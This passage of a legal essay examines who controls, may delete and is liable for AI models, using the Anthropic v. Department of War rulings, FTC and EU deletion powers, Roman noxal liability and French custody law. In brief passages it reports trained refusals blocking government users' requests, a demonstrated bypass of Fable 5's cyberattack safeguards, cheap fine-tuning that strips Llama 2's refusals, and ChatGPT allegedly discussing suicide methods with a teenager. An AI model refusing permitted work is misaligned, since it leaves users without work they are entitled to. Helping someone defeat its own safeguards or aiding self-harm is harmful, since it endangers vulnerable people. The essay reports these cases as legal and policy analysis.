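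The facts come mainly from the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the company that the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He said that if Anthropic didn't give in, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

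He chose the label and applied it under two separate statutes. The department gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and Anthropic sued in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August, chiefly because she found that the government was punishing the company for criticism. The department had first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not access, alter or shut down the model, or see what the department typed. Only the department, which had the copy, could turn it off. Anthropic's limits on use were just promises in a contract. To change Claude's behaviour, it would have had to train a replacement, which the department would have tested before using. Miller and Swift (2026) report that Anthropic also told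 the appeals court that there was no "kill switch".

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The statute in that case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude before delivery, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The department had also become unsure whether Claude would perform as needed, after a disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad.

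A refusal that the developer trains into the weights works as an off switch for one task, which the developer sets in advance and has no access to afterwards. The two courts gave such refusals very different weight. Lin noted that when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic promptly worked to fix the problem. The statutes in the two cases also differ. The one in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", a word that is hard to apply to a supplier negotiating openly over its terms.

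The Washington majority did not require a hostile motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the judges read "manipulate" to mean arranging or controlling something skilfully, so only Anthropic's actions mattered. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the department disliked would count as manipulating the product. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, thinks the ruling undermines ordinary commercial contracts.

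The majority has a practical point, because an army that depends on a model has good reason to care who else can limit it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing Katsas worried that the model was still unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". But those concerns apply to every large model, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in this respect than anyone else's.

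Having a copy also doesn't give the department everything an owner would have. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the department needs military AI systems it can modify and upgrade. In Honoré's terms, the department had possession and a limited right to use the model, while Anthropic kept the practical ability to produce the next version.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

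If the ruling stands, shared title would make it much harder to sell a model to the military. The statute applies to "any person", and a co-owner with a right to stop D's model could deny its use at least as effectively as Anthropic could. The department would probably want its own copy and a written waiver from everyone with a veto, which could mean D, P and all 1,000 authors.

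## When can a court or government order a model deleted or withdrawn?

The Roman rule on beams, under which the owner was paid double and the house was left standing, came from the Twelve Tables, Rome's earliest written code. In Moyle's translation of the Institutes, the rule covered all building materials, and the owner kept title to his beams. If the house fell down for some other reason, he could reclaim them unless he had already sued for the double payment.

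A house is usually worth far more than any beam in it, and the people living there may have done nothing wrong. The rule also stopped the beam's owner from threatening demolition, which a builder would pay almost the price of the house to avoid. S could make the same threat if a court were ready to destroy D's model, and D might then pay S far more than the $20 million due under the Roman measure.

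Double payment is a poor remedy if the model itself causes the harm, for example by identifying people from photographs they never agreed to share. Modern law therefore allows destruction of the model as well as payment, and several bodies can order destruction or something close to it.

| Who decides | What they can order | What they must find | Use against a model so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US federal court, under copyright law | Destruction or other disposal of infringing copies and the articles that produce them | Infringement, and a good reason not to settle for money | None known |
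| The US Federal Trade Commission | Deletion of data and of models built on it | Unfair or deceptive conduct, or breach of a privacy statute | Several, nearly all by settlement |
| EU data protection authorities | A ban on processing personal data, or its erasure | A breach of the GDPR | Bans on services such as ChatGPT |
| The European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | A breach of the developer's duties, or a serious risk across the EU | None known |
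| The US Commerce Department | A licence requirement for foreign access | A national security ground | Two Anthropic models in June 2026 |

### Destroying infringing copies

Section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act (*17 U.S.C. § 503*, FindLaw) lets a court order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies as part of a final judgment. It also covers plates, moulds, tapes and other articles that could be used to reproduce those copies. A model that has memorised a novel might count as a copy of it, or as something like a printing plate, since users can get the novel out of it. A model that can't reproduce any of the plaintiff's books is much harder to fit into either category.

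Judges don't have to destroy infringing articles. According to a legislative note in PolicyRisk's *Title 17*, Congress wanted to let courts sell them, give them to the claimant or dispose of them in some other way that avoids needless waste. So in theory a judge could give S a copy of D's weights, much as the New York court was prepared to leave the whisky with the owner of the corn.

No American court appears to have used section 503(b) against a trained model. When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it asked for an order under that section to destroy all GPT models and training sets that incorporated its articles. The Bartz settlement let Anthropic keep its models, though *Deletion is not infringement* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) quotes the plaintiffs' lawyers, who presented the destruction of the torrented files as a valuable part of the deal.

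Claimants have also struggled to get narrower orders. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused to stop Anthropic from training Claude on song lyrics while music publishers were suing the company. She thought the publishers had not shown any harm that money couldn't repair. Their catalogue was also so large and changeable that Anthropic could not have been sure which lyrics the order covered. The Munich court, by contrast, could forbid OpenAI to reproduce nine named songs because GEMA had listed them. There are also technical obstacles to ordering unlearning, because models have often kept most of what developers tried to remove. Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims* is too optimistic in concluding that the obstacle is legal and not technical.

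S would have a better chance after winning at trial, when the court would know which books D had copied. S would still have to satisfy the test in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case that courts also apply to copyright, by showing that money is not enough, that the order would not be unduly hard on D and that it would not harm the public. S supplied 5% of D's inputs and had a licence price, and hospitals depend on the model, so a judge would probably award money instead.

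### Models built on improperly obtained data

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has gone further than the copyright courts. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data by deception, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. The company was already bankrupt, so the order had little practical effect.

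Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app called Ever, was still in business when it settled with the FTC in 2021. According to the FTC, it misled users about its use of facial recognition and kept photos it had promised to delete when people closed their accounts. It had also used faces from its users' photos to develop software that it sold to other businesses. The settlement required the company to delete the facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos, the photos of people who had closed their accounts, and the face data of people who had not consented to its collection.

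Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wanted companies to lose the technology they had built through deception. World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* quotes his criticism that the commission had previously let offenders keep technology that derived much of its value from "ill-gotten data". The criticism is fair, since a company that deletes only the photos keeps the technology that makes money. But Everalbum probably lost little, because it had closed the Ever app in 2020 and said that it had since released a face recognition model trained without the app's photos.

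The FTC has used the same remedy in quite different cases:

| Company | What it did, according to the FTC | What it had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| WW International (formerly Weight Watchers), 2022 | Collected data from children as young as eight through a diet app, without their parents' permission | The children's data and any models or algorithms built with it; it also paid $1.5 million |
| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, 2023 | Used facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters | The images and any models or algorithms derived from them; it also had to tell third parties to delete theirs |
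| Gravy Analytics, a location data broker, 2025 | Sold records of people's movements without proper consent | Its historic location data and products developed from it |

Rite Aid's case differs from the others because the model itself had hurt people. The FTC also banned the company for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance in its shops, so it couldn't buy another system.

The FTC relies largely on companies' own word that they have deleted a model. Everalbum and WW had to confirm the deletion in sworn statements, and Everalbum also had to file a compliance report after a year. MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* says the commission agreed to publish the report, which a privacy group had requested. A company that breaks an FTC order risks penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, and an employee who knows about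 a hidden copy can report it. But a hidden copy is hard to detect, because nothing is visibly missing and an inspector would have to know where to look.

The definitions in these orders are also broad. They typically cover anything developed "in whole or in part" with the data, which, read literally, includes a new model trained on the old one's answers. Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that deletion can be grossly disproportionate because the orders apply however little the data contributed. If D had collected one training document in 100,000 from children without permission, the same wording would require it to delete a $1 billion model. Wilf-Townsend would have judges consider how culpable the developer was, how much each side stands to lose and whether a narrower order would be enough.

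Courts have had little chance to consider that proposal because companies usually accept these orders in settlements. No FTC order appears to have covered a large general-purpose model. A developer with $1 billion at stake would be much more likely to contest such an order, and nobody knows what a court would let the FTC require.

### European regulators and personal data

Under Article 58 of the GDPR, national data protection authorities can ban a company from processing personal data or order it to erase the data. Italy's authority imposed such a ban on ChatGPT in March 2023. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored the service four weeks later after adding privacy notices and a way to object to training on personal data, but it did not change the model.

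In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, said that an authority may order a developer to erase unlawfully processed data or, if that is not possible, the whole dataset or even the model. The order must be proportionate. The Board also said that if nobody could realistically extract personal data from an unlawfully trained model, the GDPR would not apply to later uses of it, so the unlawful training would not make those uses unlawful. This is close to the Roman idea that the maker owns a thing that nobody can turn back into its materials.

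In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the Chinese company Alipay to destroy a model. The regulator found that Kakao Pay, a payment app, had sent Alipay data on about 40 million users without proper consent. Alipay had used the data to build a model that scored customers on whether they were likely to have enough money to pay. This was an easier case than D's, since the model did one job and depended on data from one source.

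### The European Commission's power of recall

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also retrieves or disables copies that customers already have. Before making such a demand, the Commission can open talks with the developer and accept binding commitments. A developer that refuses to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

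Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not appear to have ordered any model off the market.

The Commission's power is over the developer, so it would deal with D, while national authorities would deal with the hospital's diagnostic tool. If D had delivered copies that it could not access, as Anthropic had to the Pentagon, D could do little to carry out a recall except ask its customers to delete them.

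### Two models withdrawn in an evening

A directive under US export control law led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. The company had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, it received the directive, which required it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everybody.

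Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed someone had shown officials a way around Fable 5's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, previously known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them too. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

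The legal basis for these controls was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department relied on its power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule about goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology, and it had advised companies three times since 2009 that using software remotely was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

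The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that the department often sends such private letters to chip exporters, but had never sent one so broad. Because the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, some people suspected that the government was singling the company out. Publishing the order and its reasons would have let others judge whether that suspicion was fair.

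On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, as Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Before then, Legion, a legal technology start-up with employees in Canada, had sued the government, complaining that each day without Fable 5 disrupted its product and operations, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S.* Legion dropped the case after it got the model back (its law firm, Spencer Fane, has commented on the dismissal), so no court decided whether the order was lawful.

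Anthropic kept the weights throughout, so it could restore both models within three weeks. A deletion order based on the same evidence would have caused permanent damage.

### Laws that require an off switch

California nearly required developers to be able to shut down large AI models. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million of computing to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and all copies of the model, including modified versions, that the developer controlled. Legislators had limited the requirement to those copies after makers of open-weight models objected that they couldn't shut down copies on other people's computers.

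Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it regulated models by size, though a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. The second objection is weaker against the shutdown duty than against the rest of the bill, because a developer may need to stop a model when people use it in ways the developer didn't foresee.

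Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't let the state withdraw a model or require developers to build in a shutdown capability. New York has a similar law. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the EU's AI Act will require those systems to have a stop button or similar procedure. The hospital's diagnostic tool would probably need one, but stopping the tool would leave D's model running everywhere else.

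Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a much stronger federal power in November 2026. The government could block the release, training or internal use of a frontier model if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation, including mandatory testing, outside evaluators inside the laboratories and a limit on how fast AI can help to build better AI. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei's condition that a "well-defined administrative process" should govern decisions to block a model, to prevent arbitrary and secretive ones. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that condition after the events of June.

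Amodei opposes a general pause. But Michael Parekh, in his newsletter *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls the plan close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a training run if it judged the model too capable for its safeguards, even if no harm was imminent. This would reverse the usual order of property law, in which an owner may make a thing and is held responsible for it afterwards.

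David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry gains control of its own regulation, often to keep competitors out. The worry is reasonable, since Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers that a new laboratory can't, and its staff would know more about frontier models than most officials. But an agency that could stop a training run would also have power over Anthropic. Whether the plan protects the largest companies depends on who runs the agency and which models it covers.

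Sacks would instead leave safety to developers, who he thinks are responsible for it. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him saying in September 2026 that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". That month, six AI companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Amodei objects to self-regulation because a single company that defects can put the public at risk.

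The administration's record is awkward for Sacks because in June it took two models away from all their users without a published rule. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives at leading AI companies considered this improvised approach more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed.

### Deterrence and the people who use the model

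The main argument for deletion is that payment may not deter a developer that expects to get away with it. Suppose D saves $10 million by using S's works without a licence and has a 25% chance of getting caught. If D then owes only the licence price, its expected cost is $2.5 million, so it expects to gain by taking the works. Under the Roman rule the expected cost is $5 million, which is still less than the licence price. If a court destroys the model and D has to spend $160 million on another, the expected cost is $40 million, and D would buy the licence.

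But D would also buy the licence if it owed more than $40 million when caught, because with a one-in-four chance of being caught, it would expect to pay more than it saves. A $45 million award would therefore deter D and let the hospital keep its diagnostic tool. American copyright law already allows awards well above this for registered books.

Deletion, like the old penalty for wilful mixing, is an erratic punishment. A developer that used the same books in a model worth $5 million would lose far less than D for the same wrong.

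Deletion makes more sense when the developer can't pay, or when continued use of the model causes the harm. Fining Rite Aid would have done little for its customers if the company had gone on accusing them. Deletion also makes sense when the law doesn't treat the right as something for sale. A company that used children's data without their parents' consent doesn't get that consent by paying the government.

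Judges and regulators can protect innocent users by choosing when an order takes effect. A court could give D a year to train a replacement without S's works, so the hospital would have time to test it. The delay would not solve the holdout problem, because D would still have to pay for retraining and S could still offer to waive the order for a price. If D had kept S's works in a removable module, the court could order it to remove only that module. A year's delay would defeat the purpose of an order against a dangerous model, so a regulator could suspend the model at once, as the Commerce Department did, and decide later whether to require deletion.

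### Once copies are public

American injunctions bind the parties, their agents and people who knowingly help them disobey. A court could order a defendant to delete its copy of an open-weight model, and hosting sites would probably remove theirs when they learned of the order. But the order usually wouldn't bind an unrelated person who had already downloaded the file. If 10,000 people had copies and 99% deleted theirs anyway, 100 copies would remain, and any one of them could be used to put the model back online.

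In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. The weights of its R1 model stayed online under a licence that let anyone use them, so the model was still available. Italians who ran R1 at home sent no data to DeepSeek, so the order's privacy aim was met for them.

An order can still greatly reduce ordinary commercial use after a model's release. The hospital has lawyers, insurers and a reputation to protect, so it would probably stop using a model that a court had ruled against. Cloud companies would be reluctant to host it. If S objects to businesses profiting from S's books, an order that drives those businesses away achieves most of what S wants.

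An order to delete a model achieves much less when the model helps people make weapons, because anyone who wants it for that purpose is unlikely to delete it. To prevent such use, a government has to act before release and keep the model file from being stolen. Amodei's proposal covers action before release, and he also calls for strong security for model weights. Stanton reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January, partly to improve that security.

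## Who is liable when a model causes harm?

Deleting a dangerous model prevents further injuries but does not compensate the people it has already hurt. Suppose the hospital's diagnostic tool, which runs on D's model, misses the same treatable illness in 1,000 patients, and their claims average $500,000, for a total of $500 million. If liability follows ownership, the patients can sue everyone who owns part of the model, including novelists with no connection to the hospital. If liability follows control, they can sue D and the hospital, regardless of who owns the model.

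Liability in modern law depends mostly on what people did, so owning a thing that hurts somebody doesn't usually make the owner liable. There are exceptions, such as New York's rule that a car's owner is liable for the carelessness of anyone who drives it with permission. Roman law went much further in holding owners liable.

### Handing over the wrongdoer

Roman law treated enslaved people as property and made owners liable for their slaves' wrongs. Under *Book IV* of Justinian's Institutes, the victim of a theft or injury by a slave could sue the owner, who could either pay the damages or hand the slave over to the victim, which lawyers call noxal surrender. The rationale was that a slave's wrong should not cost the master more than the slave himself. *The Slave as Man (cont.). Non-Commercial Relations (cont.). Delicts by Slaves* (2010) traces this choice back to private vengeance, which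 gave way to agreed payments and later to payments due as of right. Under the Twelve Tables, the owner of a horse that kicked someone could likewise pay the damages or hand over the horse.

Liability moved with the slave or the animal. A buyer became liable for wrongs committed before the sale, and a freed slave became liable for his own. If an animal died before the lawsuit formally began, the claim ended. A similar rule for AI would give D a strong reason to delete its model as soon as it learned about the patients.

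Under Roman law, an owner who knew about a slave's wrong and could have prevented it owed the full damages and could not surrender the slave instead. The rule appears in the Digest, Justinian's collection of earlier jurists' opinions, translated by Scott (1932) in *The Digest or Pandects*. An owner who saw the wrong happen from across a river did not count as knowing about it, because he had no power to intervene. Under this rule, if D's own tests had shown that the model missed the illness, D could not have limited its loss by giving up the model.

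The Digest also tied liability to actual power over the slave, sometimes rather than to ownership. Someone who honestly but wrongly believed that he owned a slave was liable for the slave's thefts, and the true owner wasn't. The jurist Gaius extended this to people who held slaves dishonestly, because it would be absurd to burden honest possessors and leave robbers safe. Sending the slave away to avoid a lawsuit didn't remove liability. But an owner who had lent a slave to someone remained liable, and a creditor who held a slave as security for a debt was not.

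The rule on wild animals was much more lenient toward owners. If a bear escaped and hurt somebody, its former owner could not be sued under the Twelve Tables, because his ownership had ended with the escape. Leaked model weights are a lot like the escaped bear, and a rule that freed D from liability as soon as it lost control of them would reward poor security. The Romans partly addressed this problem with a separate edict that banned keeping bears, lions and dogs near a public road and required an owner who broke it to compensate anyone the animal injured.

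Surrender would work badly for a file. D could hand over the weights and keep a copy, so the law would have to require it to delete every copy it controlled. The patients would also have little use for a faulty diagnostic model. There are 1,000 of them, and when a slave had harmed several people, he went to whoever won a judgment first, and the others could not then enforce theirs.

Limiting an owner's loss is a more useful idea than the surrender itself. Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, describe the Roman rules on slaves' business contracts. A master who put a slave in charge of a shop or a ship owed all the debts that fell within the job. If the slave traded with a fund the master had set aside for him, called a *peculium*, the master generally owed no more than the fund contained. Heine and Quintavalla suggest similar rules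 for AI. The owner would be fully liable for the tasks it gave the system, and liable up to a fixed sum when the system was free to make its own deals.

A cap is fairer to a supplier, who can check the size of the fund before doing business, than to a patient, who had no say in which model the hospital used. Heine and Quintavalla accept that insurance might have to cover injuries like the patient's. They also propose reviving a Roman claim against masters who had profited from a slave's deal without authorising it, for cases where nobody can tell whether a person or an AI made the mistake. On that reasoning, S could owe something just for having received part of the model's income.

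### Dr Franck's stolen car

French law more clearly ties liability to control. Article 1242 of the Civil Code makes people liable for damage caused by things in their "custody" (French Business Law, *Article 1242 of the French Civil Code*). In 1930, in a case about a truck that seriously injured a pedestrian, France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, ruled that the custodian could not escape liability by disproving fault. *Custodian's Liability*, an entry in Max-EuP, an encyclopedia of European private law, explains that this liability now depends on possession of the thing.

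The court had to decide what custody meant after a car theft on Christmas Eve 1929. A doctor named Franck had lent his car to his son, who parked it in Nancy. A thief took it that night and ran over and killed a postman named Connot, whose family sued Franck. In 1941 the court held that Franck still owned the car but was no longer its custodian, because he had lost the use, direction and control of it. The family had a good claim against the thief, but the police never identified him.

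If hackers stole D's weights, the Franck rule would probably protect D even if it had guarded them badly. A Cameroonian court took a stricter view in a 1972 case that AHJUCAF (2023), an association of French-speaking supreme courts, reprints. The owner had lent his car to a man whose nephew stole it. The judges held that a theft freed the owner from liability only if it was unavoidable. They found this owner exceptionally careless because the car lacked a security lock. That seems a better rule for weights, because a developer is far better placed to prevent the theft than a stranger harmed by the model, and someone who steals a valuable model would probably be hard to find or sue.

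An owner who hands a thing to someone else can keep custody of it. Delebecque, in *La responsabilité civile*, gives the example of a company that hires out a car with a driver. In a 2020 case, the court held that an eleven-year-old who had used a gun without its owners' permission had never had direction or control of it, since the owners could have locked it away. Belgian judges similarly held in *Cour de cassation, 1re chambre, 20 mars 2003* (2006) that a person who borrowed a defective thing in its owner's absence was not its custodian.

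These cases suggest that D keeps custody of a model that customers use over the internet, because D can monitor, restrict or stop their use. A hospital that runs its own copy looks more like the custodian than D does. French law also recognises joint custody, as in a 1984 case about boys who had smoked together and started a fire with their cigarette ends. D and the hospital could be joint custodians if they ran the tool together. S would not be custodians, whatever share of the title they had, because they never used or directed the model.

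### Structure and behaviour

A thing can also do harm because of how its maker built it, even when the person using it has done nothing unusual. French courts dealt with this by giving the user custody of the thing's behaviour and leaving the manufacturer with custody of its structure. Delebecque cites a 1975 ruling that applied the distinction to a bottle of fizzy water. *Scientific Innovations in French Liability Law* lists this division among the ways French law adjusted to new technology.

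The distinction applies to things with their own internal force. Farnocchia discusses a fire in a cargo of oilcake, an animal feed that can ignite by itself. A handling company had stored the cargo and seemed to have use, direction and control of it, but the court left open the possibility that the cargo's owner was liable. In 2003 the Cour de cassation refused to apply the distinction to cigarettes.

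A model seems like a good candidate, since it can do things that neither its maker nor its user intended. D would be liable for the weights, and the hospital for how it used them, including its instructions to the model and whether a doctor checked the results. But it would often be hard to tell which had caused a missed diagnosis. The same weights might identify the illness when the hospital asks for a list of possible conditions and miss it when the hospital asks for the single most likely one. The hospital would then blame the weights and D the question, and each would be partly right. It is also unsettled whether a file counts as a "thing" under Article 1242.

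### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new product liability directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's machine or over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products, and lawyers have long argued over whether it covers software.

A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. Judges can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, they can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private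 property and loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so an investor who lost money by following a chatbot's bad advice would have to sue under another law.

The main defendant is the manufacturer, which roughly means whoever developed the product or sold it under their own name. The hospital would count as a manufacturer of the tool it built for its own use. D would count as the manufacturer of a component, the model, and would be liable if a defect in the model had made the tool defective. The patients could claim the whole sum from either, and the hospital and D would then settle how to split it. D could not avoid this liability with a disclaimer in its terms, because the directive doesn't let manufacturers contract out of liability to injured people.

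Title has almost no bearing on this. A patient might try to argue that P and S supplied components, since the definition of a component includes raw material. But under the directive's preamble, information is not a product, and the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. An American appeals court reached a similar result in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), where two people needed liver transplants after relying on a reference book and eating wild mushrooms. The court held that the publisher was not liable, because product liability covers objects and not the ideas in a book. If S's novels contain bad medical advice and D's model repeats it, D is responsible.

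The directive gives great weight to control. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. That defence fails if the defect came from something still within its control, such as a software update or the lack of an update needed for safety. Since D can update a model on its own servers at any time, it remains responsible for the model's safety long after release. The old French distinction matters much less here because D controls the structure continuously.

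Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others or puts it into use, becomes a manufacturer too. If product safety law sets no threshold for a substantial modification, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and create a new hazard or increase the risk. A company that retrained D's model to give medical advice without warnings would probably meet this test.

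Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if its developer supplied it outside any commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a small model is not liable under it. A company that builds the volunteer's model into a product it sells can be liable for the model's defects, and has nobody to recover the compensation from. The exception is harder to apply to a large company that gives away its weights to attract paying customers. Courts will have to decide whether the lack of a charge matters more than the business purpose.

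### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act puts regulatory duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as documenting it and having a copyright policy. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission said that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification.

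If D used 6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train its model, a fine-tuner would need to use more than 2 × 10²⁵ to become a provider. That would cost many millions of dollars. When the Commission wrote the guidelines, it accepted that few modifications reached the threshold.

The amount of computing used to modify a model is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed most of that model's tendency to refuse harmful requests for less than $200, using one graphics chip. Someone who did this to D's model would fall far below the Commission's threshold, but might still have substantially modified the product under the liability directive, which considers risk. A fine-tuner could therefore owe an injured person $1 million in damages without having any of a provider's duties, and a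 company that read only the guidelines might not expect that liability.

### The American lawsuits

In 2025, families began suing OpenAI over deaths. In the best-known case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August, the plaintiffs are the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who killed himself that April. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They claim that the product was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings, and that OpenAI was negligent. OpenAI replied that Raine had violated the terms of use by bypassing its safeguards, and that the chatbot had urged him many times to seek help. Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides.

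The defendants in these cases are people and companies that allegedly made decisions about the product. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI, its chief executive and Microsoft. Microsoft owned a large stake in OpenAI, but the estate's claim against it relies on the allegation that it approved the model's release. An investor that had only put in money would be much harder to sue.

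Suppliers can also be sued. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, who had become attached to a role-playing chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas or expression in it. The judge also let claims proceed against Google, which had allegedly supplied technology for the app. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Google's contribution was enough to make it liable.

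### Laws and bills on who must answer

Since 1 January 2026, under a California law known as AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. D could still argue that its model didn't cause the injuries, that nobody could have foreseen them or that the hospital was partly to blame. The law doesn't make anyone liable who otherwise would not be, and it doesn't mention people who merely own a share of an AI system.

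U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. A company that deployed a system would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

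Some state bills would explicitly make owners liable. Ohio's House Bill 469, also from September 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient, bar them from legal personhood and make the owner or user responsible for harm that a system causes. Developers would still be liable for defects. This bill will also lapse unless it passes before the legislature's session closes at the end of 2026. A similar Missouri bill failed in 2025. Idaho and Utah already have laws that deny AI legal personhood, but those laws don't specify who is liable for harm.

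Such bills are presumably aimed at businesses that buy or run AI systems, and "owner" works well enough for them. The term would work badly for D's model if courts ever divided ownership of it. A novelist with 0.005% of the weights would be an owner, and might be liable for harm at a hospital she had no power over.

### Would the authors still want a share?

If co-owners owed damages in proportion to their shares, D would owe $400 million of the patients' $500 million, P $75 million and S $25 million. S's share of the model is worth $50 million, so they would be left with $25 million, compared with $10 million from a licence fee. Each of the 1,000 authors would have $25,000 instead of $10,000. The fee would be better only if the damages exceeded $800 million.

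Joint liability is far more dangerous to the authors, because the patients could demand the whole $500 million from any co-owner, who would then have to recover the others' shares from them. This matters most if D goes bankrupt. If D pays $100 million before its money runs out and P pays another $100 million, the remaining $300 million comes to $300,000 for each author. If only 100 authors have any savings, it comes to $3 million each.

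| Rule | D | P | S | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners pay by share | $400 million | $75 million | $25 million | Nothing as an owner |
| Owners are jointly liable | Up to $500 million | Up to $500 million | Up to $500 million | Nothing as an owner |
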